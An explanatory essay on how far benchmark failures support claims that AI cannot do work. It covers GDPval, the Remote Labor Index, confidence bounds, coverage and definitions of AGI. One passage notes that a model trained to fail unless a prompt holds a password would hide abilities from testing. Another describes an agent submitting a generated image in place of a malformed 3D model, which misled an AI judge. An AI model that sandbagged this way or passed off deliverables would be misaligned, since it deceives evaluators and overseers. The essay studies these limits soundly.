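*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, the researchers chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks in O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database, were digital, weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. They used a language model to classify each task.

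Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then turned pieces of their own work into tasks. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and the document or other product the professional delivered. The full set contains 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a "gold" subset of 220, five per occupation.

Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from the AI and the professional, spending over an hour on the average comparison. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. That is closer to human performance than it looks, because an equally good second professional would win only half of the comparisons, or slightly more than half with ties included.

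A loss in such a comparison is also weak evidence of inability. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts re-examine the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". In another 23%, the experts preferred the model's version, and in most of the rest they considered it acceptable but weaker than the human's. Counting every loss as a task GPT-5 could not do would therefore have overstated the amount of unusable work more than threefold.

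### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) took online freelance work as their domain and started with the 64 categories of work on the platform Upwork. They excluded categories that involve physical labour, that take a long time to evaluate (such as improving a site's search ranking) or that evaluators could not easily judge in a web browser, which left 43. Freelancers sold them finished projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and the delivered work. After several rounds of filtering and a few dozen additions from other sources, the benchmark had 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours.

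An AI deliverable passes if it is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three evaluators judge each deliverable by majority vote. By this standard, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six.

The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that passed, which catches false successes but not false failures, and false failures are the errors that matter for a claim of inability.

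Some of the failures look fixable. Evaluators found corrupted, empty or unusably formatted files in 17.6% of deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%. METR would probably count at least some of these as spurious, since an agent could have caught them by opening its own files before handing them in. Poor quality, the most common problem, affected 45.6% and is harder to treat as spurious. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

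Scores have since risen a great deal. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (mid-2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of projects, Opus 4.8 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%. The testers had also changed the set-up, giving each model up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with over thirty professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it had no more objections or the budget ran out. The increase therefore comes from both better harnesses and better models, in unknown proportions. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives later figures from Anthropic's published comparisons: 41.3% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

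The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on older models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show its 3D model, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. To notice this, the judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current agents are poor at operating the software this requires.

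### Why the two verdicts differ

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 44 mainly digital occupations | Freelance projects in 23 categories |
| Origin of the tasks | Experts adapted their own work | Freelancers sold finished projects |
| Size | 220 tasks in the gold subset | 240 projects |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Pass mark | Expert rates it as good as the human's or better, without labels | At least as good as the human's, and a reasonable client would accept it |
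| GPT-5 in 2025 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| Best first score | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Latest best score | Above 70 (May 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) |

GPT-5 took both tests, so stronger models on GDPval can't explain the gap. Most of the gap probably comes from the kind of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration, whereas much of their own benchmark, the Remote Labor Index, consists of visual and audio production. The pass marks are fairly similar as written, though evaluators for the Remote Labor Index knew which deliverable was the human's. Task length is a less convincing explanation. Scores on GDPval fell as tasks got longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Grading GDPval's deliverables by the client's standard would show how much of the gap comes from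 the pass mark.

It would therefore have been a mistake in 2025 to infer from the 2.5% that AI could not do office work, or from the 47.6% that it could do half of it. The tasks in both benchmarks come with everything needed to complete them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, conclude that even high scores would not imply that AI could automate whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. Neither benchmark is a random sample of its domain, because experts and freelancers chose which work to submit and the researchers then removed whatever was hard to grade.

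Even within one occupation, the choice of tasks can change the result. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) bases its tasks on a survey in which over 1,500 workers said which of their duties they would like to hand over to AI. For reporters, the paper's example of a task from the GDPval benchmark is editing an article from a packet of sources already assembled. The corresponding JobBench task is to compare several years of water-quality data with official guidance and find the communities at risk. The best system scored 45.9% on JobBench, when leading models were scoring above 70 on GDPval.

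Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which their trial runs, taken together, had passed more than 90% of the grading points. This is a good way to remove broken tasks, and it makes a low score more informative about the system being tested. It also removes sound tasks that were beyond every system in the trials. A benchmark built this way can show that one system lags behind others, but it is poorly suited to finding tasks that no AI can do.

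The pass mark can have an equally large effect, because much the same performance may be reported as doing about two-thirds of the work or as being unable to do the job. Epoch AI tested models on work its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average. The next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

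### Fixed questions and the questions they represent

If the firm runs Tally a thousand times on each of its thirty-five tasks, it will know Tally's success rate on those tasks almost exactly, but it will still have seen Tally attempt only thirty-five pieces of bookkeeping. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) defines two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

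Estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may be nearly the same, but their uncertainty differs. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, shows wider confidence intervals for generalized accuracy because the questions could have been different. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark's questions but not on the wider population of questions. The common formula, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

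Keller and colleagues recommend *generalized linear mixed models*, a standard tool in other fields that few AI evaluators use. Such a model assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the system's ability and on the question, and it treats the questions as a random draw from a larger population. In a simple form:

logit(pᵢₖ) = βₖ + uᵢ, where uᵢ ~ N(0, σ²)

Here pᵢₖ is the chance that system k answers question i correctly, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value. βₖ is the ability of system k, and uᵢ is the easiness of question i relative to the average, with negative values for harder questions. The uᵢ follow a bell curve with variance σ². If βₖ is 0, the system has a 50% chance on an average question, about 88% on one with uᵢ = 2 and about 12% on one with uᵢ = −2. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages these chances over the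 whole bell curve, which includes questions nobody has written yet. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the same type of model to compare AI and human reviewers, with a random term for each scientific paper under review.

Keller and colleagues tested the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simple averaging, with narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. They require additional assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the data, though evaluators can't check whether the questions represent the population a reader has in mind. Evaluators infer the population of "questions similar to those in the benchmark" from the sample, so results from a set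 of easy invoices generalise only to other easy invoices.

The models also separate two kinds of inconsistency. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables of data on penguins and the other about spotting invalid arguments. On the penguin task, performance varied more from question to question, but repeated answers to the same question were more consistent. On the logic task, the models were more likely to get the same question right one time and wrong the next. Stable errors on particular questions suggest a narrow failure, whereas errors that come and go suggest unreliability at something the system can do. An evaluator who runs each question only once can't tell these apart. (Keller and colleagues also estimate how difficult each question is, which can provide clues to the abilities behind a score.)

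### No successes in sixty attempts

Suppose another bookkeeping product fails all sixty tasks the firm gives it. If the firm drew the tasks independently and at random, and the product's true success rate is p, the chance of sixty failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so 4.9% is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. A product with a higher rate would fail all sixty tasks less than one time in twenty. When a product fails every task, 3 divided by the number of tasks approximates this bound.

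How many failures are enough depends on the claim:

- To show that a system falls short of 90% reliability, two random tasks will do if it fails both, because a 90% reliable system would do that only 1% of the time.
- To show that it succeeds less than 10% of the time takes 29 failures without a success.
- To get below 5% takes 59, and to get below 1% takes 299.

If the thirty-five tasks are a random sample, Tally's six successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 34%, far below nine in ten. The firm can therefore safely conclude that Tally is not reliable enough for its clients' books, but not that it almost always fails.

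Suppose the sixty attempts at the other product consist of six attempts at each of ten tasks. If the product fails a task once, it will probably fail it again, so the later attempts add little information. In the extreme case, where it either always or never succeeds at a given task, the firm in effect has only ten observations. The upper bound is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) discusses the *beta-binomial model*, in which every task has its own success rate and the rates vary from task to task according to a flexible curve called a beta distribution. Applying this model to sixty failures on ten tasks gives the following bounds:

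| Correlation between attempts at the same task | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (attempts are independent) | 5% |
| 0.2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 19% |
| 1 (all attempts at a task have the same result) | 26% |

The sixty failures don't show which row applies, because estimating the correlation requires some tasks to go better than others, and here every attempt failed. The evaluator can either borrow an estimate from a similar system that sometimes succeeds or report 26%, which is safe whatever the correlation. Researchers who repeat prompts have the same problem, which is why *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives every prompt its own random term in the analysis.

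The same arithmetic applies to small subgroups in the big benchmarks. GDPval's gold subset has five tasks per occupation, and a model that failed all five could still have a true success rate of up to 45% in that occupation. The Remote Labor Index has about ten projects per category, so a model that failed every project in an average category could still have a true success rate of up to 26% there. Both benchmarks are much better evidence about their whole domain than about any single occupation or category.

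Repeated attempts at a task show how reliable a system is on that task. But if the evaluator can run sixty attempts and wants to know about the task family, it is better to try sixty different tasks once each.

### Claims about many task families

General incapacity is a claim about nearly all the task families in a domain, so the evaluator has to know about each of them. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out how much testing this takes. They define a capability as a function of the system's results over an entire task family, such as its average error rate across every environment where people will use it, or its error rate in the worst one. The evaluator then tries to infer this quantity from a limited number of queries.

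They first consider an evaluator who wants to estimate the error rate in each of m environments to within ε. If the environments have nothing in common, the evaluator needs on the order of m/ε² samples, whatever the strategy. The proof compares the environments to m coins, each slightly biased towards heads or tails. Tossing one coin gives no information about the others, and the number of tosses needed to detect a bias of size ε grows as 1/ε². For the twenty families of office work and a margin of five percentage points, m/ε² is 8,000, although the theory leaves out a constant factor.

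A claim of incapacity takes fewer tasks to support because success rates near zero are easier to estimate precisely than rates near one half. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that a system succeeds less than 10% of the time in each of twenty unrelated families, with no more than a 5% risk of error overall. With a 0.25% risk allowed for each family, the evaluator needs 57 failures and no successes in each, or 1,140 tasks across all twenty.

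Testing takes less work when environments overlap. For example, twenty kinds of shop might all have rent, wages and bank charges in their books, in different proportions. The evaluator can draw a single sample from a common mixture and reweight the results for each kind of shop. If wages make up 30% of a bakery's entries but 15% of the sample, each wage entry counts double for the bakery.

Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with the *χ²-radius*, V, which is small if one mixture resembles all the environments reasonably well. For m environments, they need on the order of (1 + V) × log(m/δ)/ε² samples, where δ is the acceptable risk of error. V is 0 if the environments are identical and m − 1 if they have nothing in common. If each kind of shop draws evenly on half of a common list of transactions, V is at most 1, so testing twenty kinds of shop takes about a tenth as many samples as testing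 twenty unrelated families. Even with a lot of overlap, the number of samples must grow with the logarithm of m. They also prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for a broad class of natural testing methods, but whether it holds for every method is an open question.

### Rules with hidden exceptions

So far the claims have been about averages. Wu and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic result for rule-like abilities, where the claim is that a system gets every case right or makes at most a certain number of errors. For example, one version of a program might add any two whole numbers between 0 and 65,535 correctly, while another is wrong on a block of 1,001 consecutive cases at an unknown place among the about 4.3 billion possible sums. An evaluator who tries a million sums will miss the block more than three times in four, and will then see identical results from both versions.

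The theorem generalises this example. For inputs of n bits, an evaluator who makes T queries can't reliably estimate the number of errors to within M if T × (2M + 1) is at most a quarter of all 2ⁿ inputs. Limiting the size of the faulty program doesn't help, because it needs only two comparisons to check whether an input is inside the block. Wu and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations, and expect something similar to hold for neural networks.

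Wu and colleagues discuss only hidden failures, but their argument applies equally to hidden successes. A million tests would usually not distinguish a program that gets every sum wrong from one that gets every sum wrong except for 1,001 in a hidden block. So testing from the outside can't establish that a system *never* succeeds, just as it can't establish that a system always does.

Random testing can establish that successes are rare. A million failures on randomly chosen sums put the success rate below about three in a million, and the theorem doesn't weaken that bound. The accountancy firm needs nothing more, because its clients' invoices arrive without regard to what Tally is good at. A low average success rate is less reassuring when someone is looking for the exceptions. A user who tries thousands of prompts isn't sampling at random, and a developer who trained a model to fail unless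 the prompt contains a password would have created just such a hidden block, which testing alone can't rule out.

The evaluator can get around the theorem by learning something about how the system works. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of ones in some subset of the input bits is odd. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that a program computes some parity function, ten random inputs will expose the wrong one with a probability of 99.9%. Knowing how a system is built can similarly support a claim that it is unable to do a task. If Tally's harness has no connection to the bank, no prompt will get it to download this month's statement, and the firm can know that without running any tests.

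## How much can be concluded when benchmarks cover only part of the work?

The accountancy firm could draw its tasks at random from last year's ledgers. Evaluators who want to know whether an AI system can do office work, or human work in general, mostly have to rely on existing benchmarks, which leave a great deal out. *Coverage* is the share of a domain's tasks that a benchmark or group of benchmarks tests. It depends on how the evaluator weights the tasks. Take one month's books for an imaginary shop:

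| Work | Tasks | Hours | Pay per hour | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering invoices | 80 | 4 | $15 | $60 |
| Matching the ledger to the bank statement | 15 | 6 | $20 | $120 |
| Working out sales tax and closing the month | 5 | 10 | $40 | $400 |

A benchmark that tests only invoice entry covers 80% of this shop's bookkeeping by number of tasks, 20% by working time and about 10% by pay. All three figures are correct. Working time is the natural weight for estimating how many hours Tally could save, and pay is the natural weight for estimating how much money it could save. To compare whole occupations, researchers can also weight by employment, so that occupations with more workers count for more.

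### What agent benchmarks cover

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared agent benchmarks with the whole US labour market. They collected 43 benchmarks with 72,342 work-related tasks that require an agent to act in an interactive environment, such as a web browser. They then used O\*NET's data on 1,016 occupations to build two catalogues of work, one divided into 23 job families, such as Legal or Management, and the other into 41 activities that occur in many jobs, such as "Getting Information".

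GPT-5 listed every job family and activity that each task belonged to. To save money, Wang and colleagues gave it a sample of 10,288 tasks, drawing from each benchmark until new tasks stopped adding categories. Human annotators checked 90 of the results and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time.

Together, the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 catalogued job families (56.5%) and 35 of the 41 catalogued activities (85.4%). These figures are generous, because a single task is enough for a category to count as covered. They also give every category the same weight, however many people work in it.

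Benchmark tasks are spread very unevenly across occupations. Most are in the Computer and Mathematical family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment by the researchers' count. Work in Management, Legal, and Architecture and Engineering is also mostly digital (88%, 70% and 71%), but these families make up only 1.4%, 0.3% and 0.7% of the benchmark examples. Benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and they include very little interaction with other people, which is part of most jobs. Wang and colleagues think developers choose convenient tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

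A job family may count as covered even if benchmarks include only its simplest tasks. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by the number of separate steps in an agent's workflow. Outside computing, business and office work, most tasks had six steps or fewer.

GDPval had the widest coverage of any single benchmark, with 11 job families and 24 activities in only 220 tasks. The Remote Labor Index appears much narrower, at five job families, but the study included only nine of its tasks, so this is weak evidence that the full benchmark is narrow.

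### How loosely a benchmark can match an activity

Hudson (2026), of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, wanted a way to shortlist language models for banking. In *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, he assigned 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 O\*NET activities and found that the benchmarks cover 24 of them. The other 17 are physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, hiring staff and resolving conflicts.

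Oddly, Hudson's 452 benchmarks reach only 24 activities, while Wang and colleagues' 43 benchmarks reach 35. This is partly because Wang and colleagues included tests of robots and of social interaction, whereas Hudson used benchmarks that appear in published results for language models. But the two studies must also have applied different standards for a match, because GDPval alone reaches 24 activities in Wang and colleagues' study, and Hudson's 452 benchmarks include two versions of GDPval. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, also count 24 activities for a single set of 615 questions about business school cases.

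Some of Hudson's matches are very loose. He lists 21 benchmarks under "Assisting and Caring for Others". Two test conversations about health, but the list also includes a test of machine translation and several versions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The bar exam appears under "Performing Administrative Activities". "Inspecting Equipment, Structures, or Materials" has 107 benchmarks, including abstract grid puzzles and mathematics problems with diagrams. Hudson acknowledges that nobody has validated the mapping, and he recommends it only for a first selection of models.

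A benchmark can share an activity's subject matter, test a skill the activity requires, or reproduce the work itself. For nursing, examples are an anatomy exam, a test of reading dosage charts, and a set of real patient calls. Only the patient calls directly measure how well a system does part of a nurse's job. The chart test can still support a claim of inability, because a system that can't read dosage charts can't safely give out medicine, whatever else it can do. Passing the test would show much less, since nurses need many other skills. A low score on the anatomy exam is only weak evidence about patient care.

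### What follows from a failure on part of the domain

Suppose that tests cover 25% of a domain, by whatever weight the evaluator has chosen, and that a system succeeds on 10% of that part. If c is the coverage, p the success rate on the tested part and q the success rate on the rest, then success over the whole domain is

S = cp + (1 − c)q

The tested part contributes 0.25 × 0.10, or 2.5 percentage points. The other 75% of the domain could contribute between 0 and 75 points, so S is between 2.5% and 77.5%. The width of this range is always 1 − c. More testing of the same quarter would make the estimate of p more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range that comes from q.

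Only an assumption about the untested part, or new evidence about it, can do that. Economists call this approach *partial identification*: they start with the range that the data alone allow and then show how much each assumption narrows it. For this example, leaving aside the sampling error in p:

| Assumption about the untested 75% | Success over the whole domain |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% to 77.5% |
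| The system cannot do half of it, for instance because it has no telephone | 2.5% to 40% |
| The success rate is at most three times the tested rate | 2.5% to 25% |
| The success rate is no higher than the tested rate | 2.5% to 10% |
| The success rate is the same as the tested rate | 10% |

People who quote a benchmark score as a system's success rate "at office work" make the assumption in the last row, usually without stating it. A random sample of the whole domain would justify it, but a collection of benchmarks chosen for convenience doesn't.

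There is some reason to think that the system does no better on the untested work than on the tested work. Benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to specify and check, and developers can also train their systems more easily on that kind of work. In the runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, agents were relatively weak at coordinating with other people, which few benchmarks test.

But benchmark builders also select for difficulty within their chosen field. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, consists of questions that every model its builders tried had failed, so ordinary questions in the same subjects should be easier. Models can also score well when researchers test a neglected field such as management, one of the most neglected families in Wang and colleagues' study. Patel and colleagues gave models written questions about strategy, finance, leadership and other business subjects,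 and had a language model grade the answers against rubrics based on instructors' solutions. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 88.4% of the available credit, although it met every rubric criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Writing a good case analysis is only part of a manager's job, but this result is a reason not to assume that AI can't do untested work.

Testing a small sample from the untested part is much better than assuming how the system would do there. If the evaluator draws ten tasks from it at random and the system fails them all, the 95% upper bound on q is 26%, and the upper limit for the whole domain falls from 77.5% to about 22%. With sixty such failures, it falls to about 6%. The evaluator would learn far more from those sixty tasks than from another thousand in the quarter that existing benchmarks already test.

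Partial coverage is more useful for refuting a claim of general incapacity than for supporting one. If tests cover a quarter of a domain and a system succeeds on 80% of that quarter, it can do at least 20% of the domain, however badly it does elsewhere. Showing that a system can do less than 10% of a domain, without assuming anything about the untested part, would take tests of more than 90% of the domain, even if the system failed every one. The 43 agent benchmarks cover far less than that. They reach 13 of 23 job families, so an agent that failed in all 13 might still succeed in the other ten.

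### Gaps inside a benchmark

An average can hide a narrow failure even within one subject. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, mention a model that scored 54% overall on a mathematics benchmark but between 27% and 74% on individual topics. Benchmark builders usually define these topics by hand and keep them broad. Bohacek and colleagues developed a method that finds much finer divisions automatically.

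Their method relies on a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of separate features. Researchers use another language model to label each feature with the concept that seems to activate it, such as cooking times in recipes. For each concept, Bohacek and colleagues then calculate two scores:

- The coverage score is the concept's total activation over all the questions in a benchmark, divided by the average for all concepts. A score of 1 means average coverage, and a score near 0 means that the concept is missing.
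- The performance score is the model's average result, in which a question counts for more if it activates the concept more strongly. If a concept has an activation of 0.6 on a question the model gets right, and 0.2 on each of two questions it gets wrong, the performance score is 60%.

They applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and ten benchmarks for facts, mathematics, reasoning and ethics. Only 314 of more than 45,000 concepts, about 1%, were missing from all ten, but nine of the ten benchmarks each lacked at least 30% of the concepts. Coverage was also very uneven. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts. The missing ones included an assistant explaining why it needs more information, and compliance with regulations.

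No benchmark needs to cover every concept, so Bohacek and colleagues had another language model pick out the missing concepts that seemed to belong to each benchmark's subject. AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, had nothing on assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively. In a separate analysis of SWE-bench, the larger set from which SWE-bench Verified comes, compilers and computer security were among the least covered concepts, which makes sense because none of its twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool. A model's failures on SWE-bench are therefore weak evidence about its ability to find security holes.

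The 1% figure is probably too reassuring, because a question may activate a concept without testing it. For example, a sum about the price of eggs may mention how long to boil them. The researchers acknowledge that the performance scores have a related weakness, since a concept may score badly only because it tends to occur in hard questions. The scores changed little when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random fifth of the examples, but that doesn't remove either problem.

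A more serious limitation for anyone investigating inability is that the method finds only concepts the model already represents in some form. If the model doesn't represent a concept at all, neither the concept nor the gap will appear in the list. Bohacek and colleagues got broadly similar themes when they used a different model's features, so using several models may help, as long as they don't all lack the same concepts.

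A benchmark can also include the right topics and still measure the wrong thing. A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues review 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to examine how well benchmark builders establish construct validity. They warn that a high score on an "intelligence" benchmark may be irrelevant or misleading if the link between its tasks and intelligence is weak, and they provide a checklist for builders of new benchmarks.

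The same warning applies to low scores. If a mathematics benchmark puts every sum in a long, confusing story, a system may fail because it misunderstands the story. Giving the system the same sums without the stories will reveal this, but counting the topics the benchmark covers won't.

### Three lists of general abilities

Evaluators can compare tests of work with O\*NET, an official list of occupations and their tasks. General intelligence has no comparable official list, so evaluators must first decide what it includes. Three recent lists of its components differ a good deal.

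*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive skills are at least as broad and deep as a well-educated adult's. It scores models on ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which human test results rise and fall together. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

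In a framework published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties. They propose that evaluators test a system on each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of people, and report where the system falls in the human range. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has released a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators, which describe five levels of performance in each of nine domains. The table lists DeepMind's faculties as given by the summary site Endigest.

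| | *A Definition of AGI* | Google DeepMind | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is on the list | Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision, hearing, speed | Perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving, social cognition | Language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation, robotic intelligence |
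| Standard | A well-educated adult | A representative sample of people | Written descriptions of five levels |
| Result | One score out of 100 | A profile | A level for each domain |

(*Metacognition* is the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning, and *executive functions* are the abilities people use to plan and control what they do.)

The choice of list affects which failures count. A system that can't pick up a cup does badly on the OECD's indicators but not on the other lists. *A Definition of AGI* starts from a psychological theory that covers touch and movement, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the definition leaves out the theory's six physical or sensory abilities. A system that constantly misjudges people's intentions does badly on the OECD and DeepMind lists, but *A Definition of AGI* has no separate ability for dealing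 with people. The standard also matters, because a system could fall short of a well-educated adult in mathematics and still do better than most people.

It is tempting to treat the OECD's levels as a ladder and assume that a system at level 3 can do everything at levels 1 and 2. The OECD's examples for its scale of knowledge, learning and memory show why this is a mistake. At level 1 it puts precise record keeping, "such as financial accounting", and at level 3 it puts writing stories and computer programming. It places language models at about level 3. Tally contains a language model and still fails at accounts, which an old-fashioned database handles without trouble. The OECD's comments on problem solving contain a similar mixture: language models can take in problems in everyday language, a level 3 ability, but are closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they can solve. (These ratings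 date from the time of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and are no guide to the systems of late 2026.)

All three lists also include faculties that lack adequate tests. The OECD found no comprehensive benchmark for creativity and relatively few for the full complexity of social interaction. It rated memory by analysing how systems work. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced DeepMind's framework and launched a public contest to build tests for it. Until such tests exist, the coverage bound also applies to general intelligence, because a system could have any score on an untested faculty.

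### Do isolated failures count against general intelligence?

*A Definition of AGI* scores GPT-5 out of ten on each of ten abilities: 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3. The zero is for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. Hendrycks and colleagues add the scores up, so GPT-5 loses ten points out of a hundred for the zero. If they had multiplied the scores, or used only the lowest, GPT-5's overall score would have been zero.

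*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the simple average because it lets great strength in some abilities offset the absence of another. A system with nine perfect scores and a zero would get 90%, even if the zero meant that it forgot everything at the end of each conversation. On this view, general intelligence requires at least adequate ability in every area, so a single gap rules it out. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition partly supports this, since a system that can't store memories doesn't match a well-educated adult. The two proposals differ in how much credit they give a system that falls short of general intelligence.

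Another argument for taking isolated failures seriously is that they can cast doubt on a system's successes. The machine that couldn't add seven ones, for example, may have solved its harder problems by recalling similar examples, which would make a whole set of results doubtful. But one strange failure isn't enough to show this. The evaluator also needs evidence that the successes disappear when the problems are changed.

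The main counterargument is that people have isolated failures too. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form lasting new memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and it would be strange to say that he had no general intelligence. Blind and deaf people lack abilities on all or most of these lists, and we don't take this as evidence against their intelligence.

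Molaison also needed care for the rest of his life, so he could not do most jobs. The questions "Is it generally intelligent?" and "Can it do most kinds of work?" may therefore have different answers, and a missing ability usually matters more for the second. Much of the dispute comes from treating them as one question.

A system may also get around a missing ability. A model that forgets everything between sessions can write notes to a file and read them later, if its harness allows this. Whether the zero for memory should then stand depends on whether the claim is about the model or the system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychological theory doesn't settle such matters. Whoever applies it to machines still has to choose the memory conditions, the weights and the rule for combining scores, and should disclose those choices.

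For claims about work, an evaluator can replace the fixed weight of 10% with the share of a domain's tasks that cannot be done without the ability. Methods such as ADeLe, which rates how much of each ability a task demands, can help estimate that share. For example, a receptionist who is supposed to recognise returning clients needs long-term memory all day, while a bookkeeper needs it much less because last month's balances are in the ledger.

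## For what period does a failure count?

The accountancy firm tested version 2.1 of Tally in the first half of September 2026. Suppose that in December a partner finds the verdict and wants to know whether it still holds. By then Tally is on version 2.4, and its maker has replaced the model inside it. Even if the verdict was correct in September, it may not apply to the current version.

Three periods matter here, and reports often merge them:

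- **The test date** covers the days on which the evaluators ran the tests and the versions of the model and harness they used. For Tally this was 1 to 12 September and version 2.1.
- **The working limit** is the time and number of attempts the system had for each task. Tally had thirty minutes and one attempt.
- **The period of reliance** is how long someone may go on acting on the verdict without testing again. The firm never set one, although disability schemes, with their waiting and look-back periods, show that people can write such limits into rules.

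A sentence like "In 2026, AI could not do a day's work" could make any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence. It may mean that the systems of early 2026 failed tasks that take a person a day, that systems failed after working for a day, or that nobody should rely on AI for a day's work before 2027.

### Old models and claims about "AI"

Academic papers are a common source for statements about what AI cannot do, but they are slow to appear. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models tested in such papers lagged behind the best available. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing patients or answering legal questions, and gave a numerical result. A DeepSeek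 language model extracted the details from titles and abstracts, and from the full text of 4,766 papers. Two human coders checked a sample of the extracted details.

To measure the distance, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they subtracted the score of the strongest model in it from that of the best model publicly available on the test date. The median gap for the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5, a later and larger model from the same company. The gap grew by about four points a year.

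Part of the lag comes from very old models. In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the strongest model was GPT-3.5 or older. Most of these papers named only "ChatGPT", which Gringras and Salahshoor counted as GPT-3.5, so the true number may be lower. When they interpreted such mentions by the paper's date instead, the overall median fell only to 9.01.

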